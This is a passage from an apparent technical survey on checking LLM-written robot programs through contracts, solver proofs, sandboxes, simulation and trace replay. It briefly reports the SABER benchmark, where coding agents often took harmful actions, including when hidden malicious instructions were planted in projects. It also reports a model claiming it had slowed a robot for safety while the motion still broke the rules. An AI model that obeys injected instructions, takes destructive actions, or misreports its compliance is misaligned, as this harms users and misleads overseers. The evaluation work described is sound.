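| GPT-4o | 6 | 7 | 8 | 14 |

Code as Policies had one attempt per task, while the other three systems could correct a program up to five times. The gap is large even among those three, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the contracts, because VeBot also has a simpler language and clearer error messages, and Nie and colleagues did not test these separately. They also define success generously, as code that runs without program errors or runtime failures, so the cup program might well count as a success.

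The comparison with ProgPrompt is still informative because ProgPrompt has the model write its own checks into each program. Nie and colleagues found that the model often left out checks for critical instructions. When the conditions are attached to the instructions, the model doesn't have to write the checks itself.

### Verification when facts are missing

A contract for opening a drawer may require the drawer to be unlocked, but the robot may not have information about whether it is. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents NeSyRo, a system that tries to get such missing information before it runs the main program. Its engineers declare each skill's preconditions and effects in advance.

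A language model first writes a specification of the task and a program. The Z3 solver then checks the program against the specification. Given a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, Z3 finds values that satisfy all of them, shows that none exist, or fails to reach an answer. To prove a property, software uses Z3 to search for a case that violates it. If none exists, the property holds for everything the constraints describe. If the check fails, the model receives the reason and revises the program.

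Passing this check only shows that the program fits its specification. NeSyRo next goes through the skills one by one and asks whether each is likely to work in the current situation. It calculates

confidence(*f*) = *C*(*f*) × *L*(*f*),

where *C* is a language model's estimate of how plausible the skill is here, and *L* is 1 if a planner can find a valid plan that includes the skill, and 0 otherwise. Because the two are multiplied, a plausible-looking call cannot make up for a failed precondition.

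If the confidence is too low, the model writes a short program, called a safe probe, to get the missing information. The probe might test whether a drawer is locked, or turn on a light to find the drawer. Probes can change the environment too, so each one goes through the same checks and may need a probe of its own. Once every skill passes, the robot runs the main program.

The simulated tests suggest that the probes matter more than the solver. The table gives average success rates over four kinds of task, calculated from the published results:

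| System | Over half of the essential facts missing | All relevant facts known |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 17.5% | 72.5% |
| Code as Policies with solver-based verification | 22.5% | 78.8% |
| NeSyRo | 61.3% | 86.3% |

Solver-based verification alone helped only a little, because logic cannot show whether a drawer is locked. The planner's half of the confidence score did matter. In a separate test with some facts missing, NeSyRo's success rate fell from 61.9% to 44.3% without the planner and to 37.1% without the language model's estimate, even though that estimate is not a proof.

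When a real robot arm lacked some of the relevant facts, NeSyRo succeeded in 57.5% of trials, compared with 10.6% for Code as Policies, and the number of irreversible actions fell from 53 to 7. Some failures were purely physical. In light-switch tasks, the arm often missed the switch, and success stayed at 20% even when the robot had all the relevant facts.

Ahn and colleagues list NeSyRo's reliance on predefined knowledge about skills as a limitation. An omission in that knowledge could make NeSyRo less safe than a system with no probes. If the contract for `find_free_spot` didn't mention the gripper, the call would look like an ideal probe, since it gathers information and appears to change nothing. NeSyRo could then insert the call at a point where the robot is holding a cup, even if the original program didn't contain it.

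### What a proof covers

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much can be proved about programs when they are short and the properties are precise. The programs control a simulated steel mill rather than a robot arm. On each pass through the rollers, the program chooses how much thinner to make the steel, how long to wait and how fast to roll. A language model wrote the programs in Python, and an automatic audit checked 174 of them.

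The audit combines checks of the code's structure, calculations of the possible range of each output, Z3 proofs, and tests on 207 inputs. It takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program. Z3 proved three safety properties for all 174 programs: they never make the steel thinner than the target, exceed the permitted reduction, or request a negative reduction. Provided the program returns normally, each proof covers all inputs in the declared ranges, which testing could not do.

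The best program passed all of this and still got stuck in 5 of 42 scenarios outside the range used to develop it. In one of them, it had to roll a slab down to 2 millimetres. When the slab was 5.400015 millimetres thick, the program had 3.400015 millimetres left to remove, just over the 3.4-millimetre limit for one pass. It therefore skipped its finishing step and requested a reduction of about 0.5 millimetres. The simulated mill does not apply reductions below 1 millimetre, so the thickness stayed the same and the program repeated the request until it ran out of passes.

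None of the audit's 11 specifications required the program to make progress. Siboni and colleagues point out that one more line would have caught the fault. It would require a reduction of at least 1 millimetre whenever that much remains and the limit allows it. But they wrote that line after seeing the failure. The model had the simulator's source code, so the mill's threshold was not hidden from it.

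The specifications also cover what the program requests but not the resulting force and torque. Over 81 test cases, the best program exceeded a force or torque limit 13 times, compared with 4 times for a simple hand-written controller. A robot program could have the same problem if a contract limited the arm's speed but not the force of its contact with a person.

A proof can also be wrong because the program was translated incorrectly. Z3 cannot read Python, so the audit translates each program into constraints. An early version of the translator kept old values when it reached code it could not translate. As a result, the translated versions of 63 programs each requested a constant reduction, yet Z3 "proved" that the requested reduction changes with thickness in the specified direction. After Siboni and colleagues fixed the fault, Z3 could not prove or disprove this property for any of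 the 174 programs. Robot code often calls compiled libraries, so a translator would have many similar opportunities for error.

The main limit, even with a perfect translator, is that a proof covers only the effects that someone declared. For the cup program, a checker can prove that the hand will hold the cup when `place` begins if the contracts are complete and the starting facts are true. If one contract omits the gripper, the proof still holds, but the contracts are incomplete, so it doesn't show that the hand will hold the cup. A cautious checker could assume that a call without a reviewed contract may change anything. It would then reject the cup program, along with many harmless programs until someone reviewed the functions they call.

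### Where contracts come from

In the systems above, people wrote the contracts or specifications. This works best when the list of calls is short and they know what happens inside each one. They can also declare things that no function body contains, such as a rule against carrying a cup through a certain area.

Even a careful author has to make assumptions about the world. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that carries a cup between two tables and must not take an empty cup into one area of the workspace. The original guarantee assumes that the cup becomes full or empty only while it stands on a table, so it no longer applies when the cup unexpectedly becomes empty in the robot's hand. INPROVF then uses a language model to propose new skills, such as a route back, and formally checks that the robot could complete the task with them.

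A hidden side effect could also show up as a violated assumption if a sensor measures what changed. Skills in INPROVF can also declare intermediate states, which the contracts for the cup program omit. If `find_free_spot` opened the gripper and closed it again before returning, a contract that described only the start and end states could miss the cup falling.

Writing contracts by hand becomes harder when the model keeps adding functions of its own. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) let agents invent practice tasks in simulation and save useful parts of the successful programs. Each saved skill has code, a description, preconditions and expected effects. Before adding a skill, the system checks that the code defines a callable function, uses only known functions and does not duplicate an existing skill. None of these checks compares the declared effects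 with what the code does.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the skill library to CaP-Agent0, the agent from CaP-X, average success on one set of simulated tasks rose from 23.2% to 32.3%. But the descriptions of the published skills can omit effects. The docstring for `push_object_closed` describes finding an open drawer or door and pushing it closed, while the code also closes the gripper before pushing. Closing the gripper is sensible, but a contract based on the docstring would omit it, and a later grasp might fail because the fingers were already shut. The agents that plan and write programs also receive the code, so they might notice the omission.

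Another saved skill places an object that the robot is already holding. It opens the gripper, moves the arm away and reports success without checking that the gripper held an object or that the object reached the target. The invented `place` has the same weakness. The skill has the status "verified", which requires at least three uses and a success rate of 50% or more. A skill can earn that status by often being part of successful programs, even if its contract is incomplete. By contrast, a saved skill for picking up flat objects reports success only if the object has risen by at least 1.5 centimetres.

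Contracts can also be improved by comparing them with what happens when the skills run. In *LODGE* (Kienle, Arenz and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes preconditions and effects for actions. Much like the model that wrote the cup program, it is given the names, arguments and descriptions of the robot's skills but not their code. LODGE then runs the planned skills in a simulator, where small test functions check whether facts such as "the robot is holding this object" are true. The observed effect of a skill is the set of facts whose truth changed. If this differs from the declared effect, LODGE calls the language model again to classify the error as one in the contract, the plan or the choice of skill, and to suggest a correction.

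Running the program in a simulator could catch the error in `find_free_spot`. The simulator would follow the plan's order and run the call with the cup in the hand, and `holding(cup)` would change from true to false. This works only if the simulated call also opens the gripper, which depends on how faithfully the simulator copies the robot's software.

LODGE also compares a high-level action with the steps that carry it out. The unexpected changes are

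effects(*f*₁, …, *f*ₖ) − effects(*f*),

which means everything the steps change that the contract for *f* leaves out. Kienle and colleagues call such a change a "side effect" only if it concerns an object that is not among the action's arguments, which is narrower than the meaning used here. The dropped cup fits their definition, since the only argument of `find_free_spot("table")` is the table. These cases are harder to repair because the corrected contract needs a new variable for the other object, and the smaller model GPT-4o-mini struggled with them.

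Kienle and colleagues tested LODGE on simulated logistics and household tasks that needed 23 skills on average. In the household tasks, contracts written with GPT-4.1-mini had 0.8 wrong preconditions and 0.2 wrong effects per task. An earlier method, without the human corrections it normally uses, had 7.3 and 1.3. LODGE found working plans for 20 of 21 logistics tasks and 13 of 24 household tasks. A language model that planned directly found 17 and 13 with feedback from the same simulator, but only 1 and 3 without it. Most of the improvement in planning therefore seems to come from the simulator's feedback. LODGE has the added advantage that later tasks can reuse its contracts.

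Most skills in these tests return an error if the robot uses them in the wrong state. In another test, the robot assembles a lamp using general-purpose motions that can run in the wrong state without an error, as `place` does with an empty hand. LODGE then has to find most mistakes by comparing facts, and it can compare only facts that someone has written a test function for. The language model may invent new facts for its contracts, but LODGE does not check them against the simulator. If nobody has written a test function for the arm's speed limit, a call that lowers the limit produces no difference for LODGE to correct.

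## Running generated code in a sandbox

Contracts cover only declared effects, but when a program runs, its calls make all their changes, declared or not. An engineer could therefore find out what `find_free_spot` does to the gripper by running the cup program and watching, but on the real robot this would break a cup. *SimEX* (2026) points out that code-as-policy systems often write a program in one pass, without trial and error on the robot, and that how well the program works often depends on the functions people supply.

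A *sandbox* makes testing generated code less risky. It either limits what the running code can reach or replaces the real robot with a simulated one. Limits in the robot's own driver or controller give further protection. The table shows which effects each boundary contains.

| Boundary | What it contains | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter or container | Files, network connections and other processes on the computer | Every effect of the robot calls that the program may make |
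| Simulated robot | All motion and contact | Nothing physical, but the result may differ from the real robot's |
| Limits in the driver or controller | Speed, force and the region the arm may enter | Any harmful action within the limits |

### Why a container cannot stop the arm

Code as Policies (Liang et al.) sets a boundary in the interpreter by passing Python's `exec` a dictionary of permitted functions. A container, such as a Docker container, is a stronger boundary. It gives the program its own files and restricts its access to the network and the rest of the computer, so a faulty program cannot delete an engineer's documents.

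A robot program in a container still has to reach the robot. If the container blocks that connection, the program can't move the arm. If the container allows it, every effect of a permitted call gets through, because the purpose of the call is to change something outside the computer.

A shorter list of permitted functions doesn't solve this either. If an engineer leaves `home` and `gripper.open` out of the dictionary, the generated program can't call them, but it can still open the gripper by calling `find_free_spot`.

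The interpreter also gives little warning of physical problems. The dropped cup causes no exception, and Fu and colleagues note in the survey *Code as Agent Harness* that a robot may try to grasp an object outside its reach without causing a runtime exception.

Containers make changes easy to record and discard. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used them in *SABER* to test how safely coding agents work on software projects. Each of the 716 tasks starts with a fresh container that holds source code, configuration files and sometimes a database. The agent receives a request and works through a command line, while the test software records its commands, their outputs and evidence of what changed in the workspace.

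A run counts as harmful if a rule matches a dangerous command or an unsafe change, such as destroyed files or new access rights. A language model also checks the run's record for harms that are hard to write as rules, such as a series of steps that each look harmless. The model can add to the violations found by the rules but can't remove any.

Among the 13 models in the study, the share of runs with a harmful violation ranged from 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1, not counting runs where the model failed at the task or refused it needlessly. Newer models have since replaced the strongest of these. The average rate was 70.1% when the project contained hidden malicious instructions, and 68.3% when there was no attacker and the agent could meet a reasonable request in a safe or a risky way. In one task of the second kind, the risky way could delete a shared cache.

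Comparing the workspace before and after a command can reveal a deletion even if the command has a harmless name, so an engineer would want this check for `find_free_spot`. The comparison still depends on what is defined as relevant in the rules and the task description. Hu and colleagues also list simulated network services and the differences between a container and a full production system as limitations.

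All the damage in these tests stayed inside the containers, but code in a container with a live connection to a robot arm could still have moved the arm. An engineer can replace a damaged container but can't reverse physical damage, such as a broken cup, in the same way. For a robot, the equivalent of a fresh container is a simulator that can return every object to its starting position.

### Limits on what the robot will carry out

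Limits in the driver or controller apply to every command, whichever program sent it, and reduce the harm a wrong motion can do. For example, an arm's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so halving its speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter.

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) puts similar limits on generated code in a simulator. A coding agent writes a complete arm controller as a Python class, the simulated arm runs it, and the agent studies images and a log of the attempt before writing the next version. The surrounding software first compiles each version in an isolated namespace. If the code does not compile, lacks the required methods or raises an error when the software creates the controller, the software keeps using the previous working version.

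At each time step, the generated controller returns one action, which the surrounding software clamps before passing it to the robot. The software limits each coordinate of the hand's requested displacement to between −2 and 2, and the gripper command to between −1 and 1. If the controller raises an exception, the software sends a zero action instead, which should stop the arm.

With this design, the generated code can affect the robot only through the returned action, so the software can check every action in one place. There is no `find_free_spot` function that could move the arm on its own. However, the model has to write the low-level control that functions such as `pick` and `place` would otherwise provide.

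Clamping limits the movement in each step but not the total. If each step can move the hand up to *d*, *n* steps can move it up to *nd*, so keeping the arm out of an area requires a separate check of its position. A zero action is safe only if the robot can safely stop where it is, which Spot may not be able to do if, for example, its arm is holding a heavy door open.

With Claude Code, the controllers reached a 100% success rate in simulation at lifting a cube after three calls to the language model, and at putting a can in a bin after two. Stacking one cube on another took 20 versions to reach 91%. When Kumar used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3 instead, it solved none of the three tasks within the same number of attempts.

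In every remaining stacking failure, the arm completed all its phases, from grasp to release, but its fingers touched the lower cube on the way down and pushed it out of place. Clamping could not prevent this because it limits the size of each action without taking the cube into account.

The limits would not stop the robot from dropping the cup either, because the fingers would open at a normal speed, inside the permitted area and without pressing on anything. From a height of one metre, the cup would hit the floor at √(2*gh*) ≈ 4.4 metres per second, which is probably much faster than an engineer would let the arm move near people.

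A more specific rule could prevent the drop by blocking the gripper's driver from opening the fingers when they are holding something and no surface is close underneath. This would need a sensor to detect the surface, and a wrong reading could stop `place` from putting the cup down.

### The cup program in three test environments

A simulated robot contains the fall, but the test is useful only if the simulated cup falls as well. This depends on which code runs when the program calls `find_free_spot`. Three versions are possible:

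```python
# Stub: returns a fixed value
def find_free_spot(surface):
    return (0.40, 0.25)

# Reimplementation: new code written for the simulator
def find_free_spot(surface):
    return simulator.free_position(surface)

# Real driver code, with a simulated arm, gripper and camera
def find_free_spot(surface):
    home()
    image = camera.capture()
    return largest_gap(image, surface)
```

The table shows what happens to the cup if the other calls get the same treatment.

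| Test environment | Cup after `find_free_spot` | Cup after `place` | `place` returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | There is no cup | There is no cup | `True` |
| Reimplementation | In the hand | On the table | `True` |
| Real driver code | On the floor | On the floor | `True` |

With stubs in place of the robot's API functions, a program normally finishes in a fraction of a second. Running it this way is a sensible first test because it can reveal a misspelled function, a missing argument or an endless loop. But the test can't reveal a side effect, because the stubs change nothing.

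The reimplementation is more misleading because it shows a cup on the table at the end. Its author probably worked from the documentation and wrote a function that only returns a position. RoboEval's symbolic simulator, by Hu and colleagues, is an environment of this kind, and the simulated gripper functions in CaP-X are also code written for the simulator. If effects(*f*) is the set of changes that the real call makes and effects<sub>sim</sub>(*f*) is the set in the simulated version, the test misses

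effects(*f*) − effects<sub>sim</sub>(*f*).

More realistic physics would not make this set smaller. Even if the simulator calculated friction and gravity perfectly, the cup would stay in the hand because no line of code opens the fingers.

Only the real driver code is sure to send the command that opens the gripper. When it does, the simulated gripper opens and the cup falls, even if nobody anticipated it. Engineers call this *software-in-the-loop* testing because the robot's actual software controls simulated hardware.

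A simulation still has to replace part of the real system, and it can omit side effects that the replaced part would produce. For example, if the developer of a simulated gripper assumed that Franka Robotics' `homing()` only takes a measurement, the simulated fingers would not open. The sandbox also needs to run the same version of the driver code as the robot, with the same settings. Timed effects such as the Tello's automatic landing only occur if the simulated clock keeps running while the program waits.

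`place` returns `True` in all three environments, so the better simulation helps only if someone checks the cup as well as the return value.

### A controller in simulation

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, built a system that comes close to the third environment. A language model writes programs in RAPID, the language of ABB's industrial robots, and the system runs them on a virtual controller in RobotStudio, ABB's simulation software. If a run fails, the model corrects the program using the controller's error messages, joint angles, input and output signals, and object positions.

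In one test, a robot with a suction tool moved boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. The program released every box with the tool at the same height, 40 millimetres above where the top of a 100-millimetre box would be. For a 200-millimetre box, this put the tool 60 millimetres below the top of the box. The code was valid and the arm could reach every position, but the box did not come off the tool. Checks of the program's structure did not detect the fault, and a review of its content detected it only partly, because the review did not model the suction tool.

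The system detected the failure because it accepted a placement only if the box no longer moved with the tool and stayed near its expected position on the pallet. A check that the suction was off would have passed despite the failure, like the check in `place`.

Another program had to build a pyramid of 14 boxes. After two attempts with unreachable targets, the third placed six boxes and then stopped because a wrist joint was out of range. The target positions and the joint angles the arm had adopted over repeated cycles together caused this. Those angles are not visible in a line of code, and a simulator that only moved each box to its target would not reproduce them. In the corrected program, the arm moved to a pose with that joint near zero before returning home.

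These are individual cases, so they do not show how often such a simulation would catch a fault. The system also needs a prepared model of the robot's workplace, and Zhou and colleagues still expect an expert to supervise the result.

### Inspecting the motion

Once a program has run in simulation, other software can inspect the motion it produced. Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, did this with programs that GPT-4o wrote for a UR3e, a small robot arm. The simulation records the arm's joint angles, the position and orientation of each link, the distances between links, and the time. Five "critics", which are ordinary functions rather than language models, then examine the record:

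| Critic | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Space usage | The arm uses over half of its permitted space, or leaves it |
| Collision | The gripper touches an object or comes too close to one |
| Joint speed | Part of the arm moves too fast |
| End-effector pose | The hand moves quickly in the direction its fingers point, so it could stab someone |
| Pinch point | Two parts of the arm come close enough to trap a hand |

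The speed critic, for instance, takes the position *p* of each link at successive times τ and calculates

*v* = ‖*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁‖ / (τₜ − τₜ₋₁).

Each critic returns "OK", a warning or an error, with an explanation. The user can then press a button that sends this explanation to the language model and asks for a corrected program.

Kim and colleagues first compared the critics with simply putting the same rules in the prompt and telling the model to check its own code. Over three tasks, programs from the prompt-only method averaged 6.3 out of 10, compared with 7.7 for programs the critics had checked. The model often wrote that it had followed the rules when the resulting motion still broke them. For example, it wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety, but the motion was still unsafe.

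Eighteen people then used the system, half of them with the critics. On the easiest task, those with critics scored 6.78 and those without scored 5.56. On the next task, the scores were 6.67 and 5.44. On the hardest, they were 5.56 and 3.89, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The critics provided these scores, so it is not surprising that people who could see the critics' feedback did better. The scores also do not measure whether the robot finished the task. One participant described a correction that left the arm stuck trying to avoid an object it could have moved over.

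This method could reveal part of what `find_free_spot` does. If the simulation ran the real function, the record would show the unexpected motion to the home pose, and the collision critic would flag it if the gripper came too close to something. But none of the five critics checks whether the hand is still holding an object, so a program that drops the cup could pass all of them. Kim and colleagues designed the critics as separate modules, which makes it easy to add one that detects the gripper opening in mid-air. The record would then also have to include the cup's position.

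When a program passes, the system sends the checked joint states to the real arm, so the arm follows the motion that the critics inspected. If the system instead ran the program again with different driver code, a call could add a motion that was not in the simulation. But the simulated scene comes from a fixed file, so the checked motion may no longer be safe if someone has moved an object.

### Predicting a run with a language model

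A simulator takes effort to set up, especially for a custom-built robot. Wang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation*, therefore asked a language model to predict what a program would do without running it. The model goes through the code and works out the robot's next state after each action. In their notation, it acts as a function

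*F*: *C* × *S* × *A* → *S*,

which takes the code, the current state and an action, and gives the next state. The model then describes the whole route in words. A second model compares this description with the user's task and reports any mismatch, and a third corrects the program.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 20 drone tasks of 6 to 19 actions each, with three repetitions. They used two language models and two flight controllers, so each method in the table has four success rates.

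| How the system checks a program | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A language model reviews the code directly | 25–55% |
| A simulator runs the code and returns numbers | 73–87% |
| A simulator runs the code and software describes the route in words | 85–93% |
| A language model predicts the route and describes it in words | 85–93% |

The predictions worked about as well as the best method with a real simulator, and much better than a direct review. Writing out each state probably makes it harder to overlook a mistake. Without running any code, the method also predicted routes with over 97.5% accuracy compared with AirSim and with PX4 in the Gazebo simulator.

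This accuracy applies only to effects that somebody described. The prompt for the predicting model contains definitions of the robot's functions and rules for how the state changes, much like those someone would write for a simulator. Given only the one-line documentation of `find_free_spot`, the model would most likely predict that the cup reaches the table. The tests also compared only changes in the drone's position and heading, so a changed speed limit would count as an error only if it altered the route.

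The prediction might improve if the prompt included the function bodies. Given the code for `find_free_spot` and `home()`, a model could predict that the gripper opens. Wang and colleagues did not report testing this, and the approach would not work for functions in a compiled library.

### From simulation to hardware

A program that works in simulation may still fail on the robot. According to *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025), Instruct2Act, an older system, succeeded in 70% of attempts in simulation and 60% in the real world. The evaluation had only 30 tasks, so the difference could be partly due to chance. Kumar tested only in simulation, and he lists sensor noise, imprecise motion and changing light among the difficulties a real robot would add. In Kim and colleagues' study, problems with the real gripper kept participants from fully seeing how their programs performed.

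For hidden side effects, it helps to separate the command from its physical result. If the same driver code runs in simulation and on the real robot with the same settings and inputs, it should send the command to open the gripper in both. The physical result is less certain. The simulated cup may land upright while the real one breaks, or the real cup may stick briefly to a rubber fingertip and fall somewhere else. A simulation with real driver code is therefore better evidence that the gripper will open than of where the cup will end up.

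A simulation can also find a real fault but show the wrong symptom. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the suction tool ended up inside the box. A real robot would presumably have pressed the box into the pallet instead. The height correction would be the same, but an engineer who relied on the simulation might expect the box to stay on the tool and overlook the risk of crushing the box.

Simulated tests can also uncover undocumented behaviour in the software around the robot. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, a function that returns the camera's position applied a correction that did not suit the simulator's image format. Together with a sign error, this shifted the calculated positions of objects by 5 to 8 centimetres. The agent adjusted the arm's motion over several versions, without stacking anything successfully, before it traced the problem to the camera calculations. This was an error in a return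 value rather than a side effect, and it belonged to the simulator. On a real robot with different camera software, the correction itself could cause an error.

### The cost of a dry run before every motion

A robot could run each program, or even each call, in simulation before carrying it out. The most obvious drawback is the delay. If a task takes time *T* and the simulation runs in real time, *n* dry runs delay the real one by *nT*. Wang and colleagues give the example of a drone that has to monitor an area for 15 minutes. With three dry runs, it would take off 45 minutes late. A simulator may run faster than real time, but the driver's timers then have to follow the simulated clock.

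The dry run also has to start from the robot's current state. Suppose the robot is holding the cup and tests only the next call, `find_free_spot`, in a simulator that starts with an empty gripper. The call opens the gripper, nothing falls, and the test passes. The simulator therefore needs a copy of the controller state and the positions of nearby objects. To find those objects, the robot may have to move its arm out of the camera's view, and that motion would also need a dry run.

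A robot's surroundings can also change during a dry run, especially a long one, so a robot that works near people still needs to check them just before it moves.

One dry run of the whole program would take less time than one before every call, and it would start with the correct sequence of states. But it tests only the path the program takes on that run. In the loop that moves several cups, a dry run with one cup would never reach the branch that calls `find_free_spot`. The engineer would have to simulate at least two cups and might not see a reason to do so.

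A company could save time by simulating only programs that call a function whose effects are labeled as risky. This would work only if the labels came from the code, not the documentation.

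## Recording and replaying runs

An engineer who runs the cup program, in simulation or on the robot, can see that the cup ended up on the floor, but not which call dropped it. To find the call, the engineer needs a *trace*, the recorded sequence of calls, arguments, results and states from one run. They can read the trace or *replay* it, which means running it again or checking it step by step.

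### What a trace has to contain

A simple log of the cup program would list five calls with their arguments and results. It would end with `place` returning `True`, so it would look like the log of a successful delivery. A trace needs more than this to expose a hidden side effect:

| What to record | Why the cup program needs it |
|---|---|
| Every call, including calls inside other calls | `home()` and `gripper.open()` are not in the program text |
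| Arguments and results | The value of `spot` makes it possible to run `place` without a new search |
| Start and end times | They link a change in the sensor readings to a call |
| Software versions and settings | Another version of `home()` might leave the gripper closed |
| Controller state before and after each call | It includes the gripper's target and the `held` record |
| Sensor readings before and after each call | The distance between the fingers and a camera image show what happened to the cup |

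Suppose the cup is 60 millimetres wide and the gripper opens to 80. The fingers are 60 millimetres apart before `find_free_spot` and 80 afterwards, which shows that the gripper released the cup during the call.

The sensors should record continuously, because readings taken only before and after a call would miss a gripper that opened and closed again in between. Timestamps also need care, because a call can return before its motion ends. The rest of the motion is then recorded during the next call, and an engineer could blame the wrong line.

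In AFT-Bench, Wang also records the model's decisions, its recovery attempts and the evidence from its checks. These records would be useful for coding agents that control robots, since they may rewrite the program during a task.

### What ROS 2 records and leaves out

Programs in ROS 2 communicate through topics, services and actions. A topic is a stream of messages, such as camera images. A service answers a request, and an action carries out a longer task and reports its progress. The recording tool rosbag2 can save all three in a "bag", which ROS 2's *Rosbag2* describes as a file of timestamped messages.

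ROS 2's *Recording and playing back data* demonstrates the tool with a simulated turtle that a user steers from the keyboard. The resulting 48-second bag contains 9 motion commands and 3,004 messages about the turtle's position. These commands and their results are much of what a trace needs.

Recording services and actions requires turning on a feature called introspection, which is off by default according to ROS 2's *Configure service introspection* and *Configure action introspection*. If a gripper opens through a service while introspection is off, the bag can show the fingers moving but not the request that moved them.

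rosbag2 also can't record a function call that stays inside one Python program. When `find_free_spot` calls `home()`, no message passes between programs until the arm or the gripper receives a command. The `held` record is a Python variable, so it would not appear in the bag either. An engineer can fix this by adding code that publishes a message at the start and end of every API call. The summary of a bag names the ROS 2 release, but the engineer still has to save the generated program and the version of the robot's driver.

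A bag can also be missing messages. rosbag2 publishes statistics about lost messages, which are worth checking because a lost gripper command looks the same in the bag as one that was never sent. Some messages, such as a map of the room, may be sent only once. If the recorder splits a long recording into several files, the later files lack the map unless the engineer sets an option to repeat it.

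To save space, rosbag2 can keep only the most recent data in memory and write it to disk on request, for instance after an error. This wouldn't help with the cup program, because it reports success and so nobody would have a reason to save the data.

### Four uses of replay

"Replay" can mean anything from reading a file to moving a real arm:

| Use | What runs again | What it shows for the cup program |
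|---|---|---|
| Play back sensor data | The vision software | Whether a new version of `largest_gap` finds the same spot |
| Check the trace against declared effects | Only the checker | `find_free_spot` changed the gripper without declaring it |
| Re-run the calls in simulation | The program, with a simulated robot | A simulated cup falls |
| Re-run the calls on the robot | The program and the real robot | A second cup falls |

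Playing back recorded sensor data is a good way to test a change to the vision software, because the old and new versions get exactly the same images. But the recording stays the same whatever the new version does, so if that version requests a view from the left that wasn't recorded, playback can't provide it.

To check a trace against declared effects, software compares the recorded states. Let changed(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ) be the set of recorded quantities that differ before and after call *f*ᵢ, and let *W*(*f*ᵢ) be the set that the call declares it may change. The undeclared changes are

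changed(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ) − *W*(*f*ᵢ).

If the declaration for `find_free_spot` came from its one-line documentation, *W* is empty, so the check reports the arm, the gripper and the cup. LODGE makes a similar comparison in a simulator, but this check also works on a recording from the real robot, without repeating the run. However, it can attribute a change to a call that didn't cause it, for example if a person takes the cup while `find_free_spot` is running.

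Re-running calls in simulation is limited by what the simulator can reproduce. Re-running them on the robot repeats their physical effects, possibly from a different starting point. For example, a recorded `go_forward` moves the robot one metre from its current position.

Replaying a run can easily repeat its physical effects by accident. In ROS 2's turtle example, playing the bag makes the turtle move again because the bag contains the motion commands as well as the positions. An engineer who recorded every topic on a real robot and played the bag back to test the vision software could also make the robot move. rosbag2 lets the engineer choose which topics to play, and it re-sends service requests and action goals only if the engineer sets extra options.

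### EffectWorld's replay verifier

In EffectWorld, the simulated office, Kovalenko and Redchych use replay to grade agents without asking a person or another model to judge. The verifier creates a fresh copy of the starting state, runs the agent's recorded calls on it, and accepts the run if it meets four conditions:

- The final state satisfies the task's goals, such as a meeting at the right time.
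- The agent's answer contains the required facts.
- Nothing unrelated to the goals has changed.
- The writes and destructive calls follow the rules for their labels, and no write that is unsafe to repeat occurs twice.

Only the rules in the last condition depend on correct declarations. The other conditions depend on the answer and the resulting state. If someone had wrongly labelled `find_free_spot` as "read", the rules would not require a gripper check before the call. The verifier would still reject the run, because the goal is a cup on the table and the cup is on the floor. The check for unrelated changes is useful in practice, since the untrained Qwen3-4B altered something it should have left alone in 10% of the office tasks.

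The verifier can therefore detect that a run failed, but the final state alone does not identify the call responsible. Another procedure by Kovalenko and Redchych comes closer to identifying it, although they built the procedure to find wasted calls. It starts from deliberately wasteful runs, which average 4.52 calls per task when 2.11 would be enough. A program looks for calls that seem unnecessary, such as a read whose result is never used. It removes the call, replays the rest, and accepts the shorter run only if it reaches the same final state with no new errors. It never removes a write or a destructive call.

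This procedure shortened every wasteful run to the same number of calls as the best plan. The rejected removals would be more useful to an engineer looking for hidden effects. If removing a supposed read changes the final state, even though the later calls receive the same values, the call must have done more than read.

### Removing calls from the cup program

The same method can find the cause of the fallen cup. The engineer runs the program in a simulator with the real driver code, leaving out a different call each time. The robot starts away from the counter. `place` needs a value for `spot`, so when `find_free_spot` is left out, the engineer supplies the position from the trace.

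| Call removed | What happens | Where the cup ends up |
|---|---|---|
| None | `find_free_spot` opens the gripper | On the floor by the table |
| `goto("counter")` | `pick` has no cup within reach | On the counter |
| `pick("cup")` | The robot carries nothing | On the counter |
| `goto("table")` | `find_free_spot` opens the gripper at the counter | Dropped at the counter |
| `find_free_spot("table")` | `place` uses the recorded position | On the table |
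| `place(spot)` | The gripper has already opened | On the floor by the table |

Only the run without `find_free_spot` delivers the cup. Removing `pick` also prevents the fall, but the robot never picks up the cup, so the engineer has to check whether the task succeeded, not only whether the cup fell.

The comparison must include the cup, because the controller ends in the same state with or without `find_free_spot`. If the engineer compared only the controller's state, EffectWorld's test would classify the call that dropped the cup as unnecessary.

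The engineer can then repeat the method inside `home()` to find the exact line that drops the cup. The cup still falls if the engineer removes the arm motion, but if they remove `gripper.open()` instead, it stays in the hand and reaches the table, provided it does not block the camera's view.

Removing one call at a time can fail if there are two causes. Suppose the program also calls `home()` directly while carrying the cup. If the engineer removes either call, the other still opens the gripper, so neither appears to be the cause. The engineer would have to remove calls in pairs, which takes 190 more runs for a program of 20 calls.

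### Timing, contact and noise on a real robot

EffectWorld can require exactly the same final state because its simulated office gives the same result every time. Even the simulated turtle in ROS 2's tutorial does not quite repeat its path when the bag plays, since small changes in timing affect it. A real robot also has sensor noise, and the cup may slide a little differently on each attempt. An engineer would have to accept two final states as equal if they differ by less than some tolerance ε:

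‖*s*<sub>original</sub> − *s*<sub>replay</sub>‖ ≤ ε.

A comparison between runs can miss a real effect if the tolerance is too large, or flag ordinary variation as an effect if it is too small. A camera accurate to five millimetres can easily distinguish a cup on the floor from one on the table, but it may be unable to detect a call that moves the cup two millimetres.

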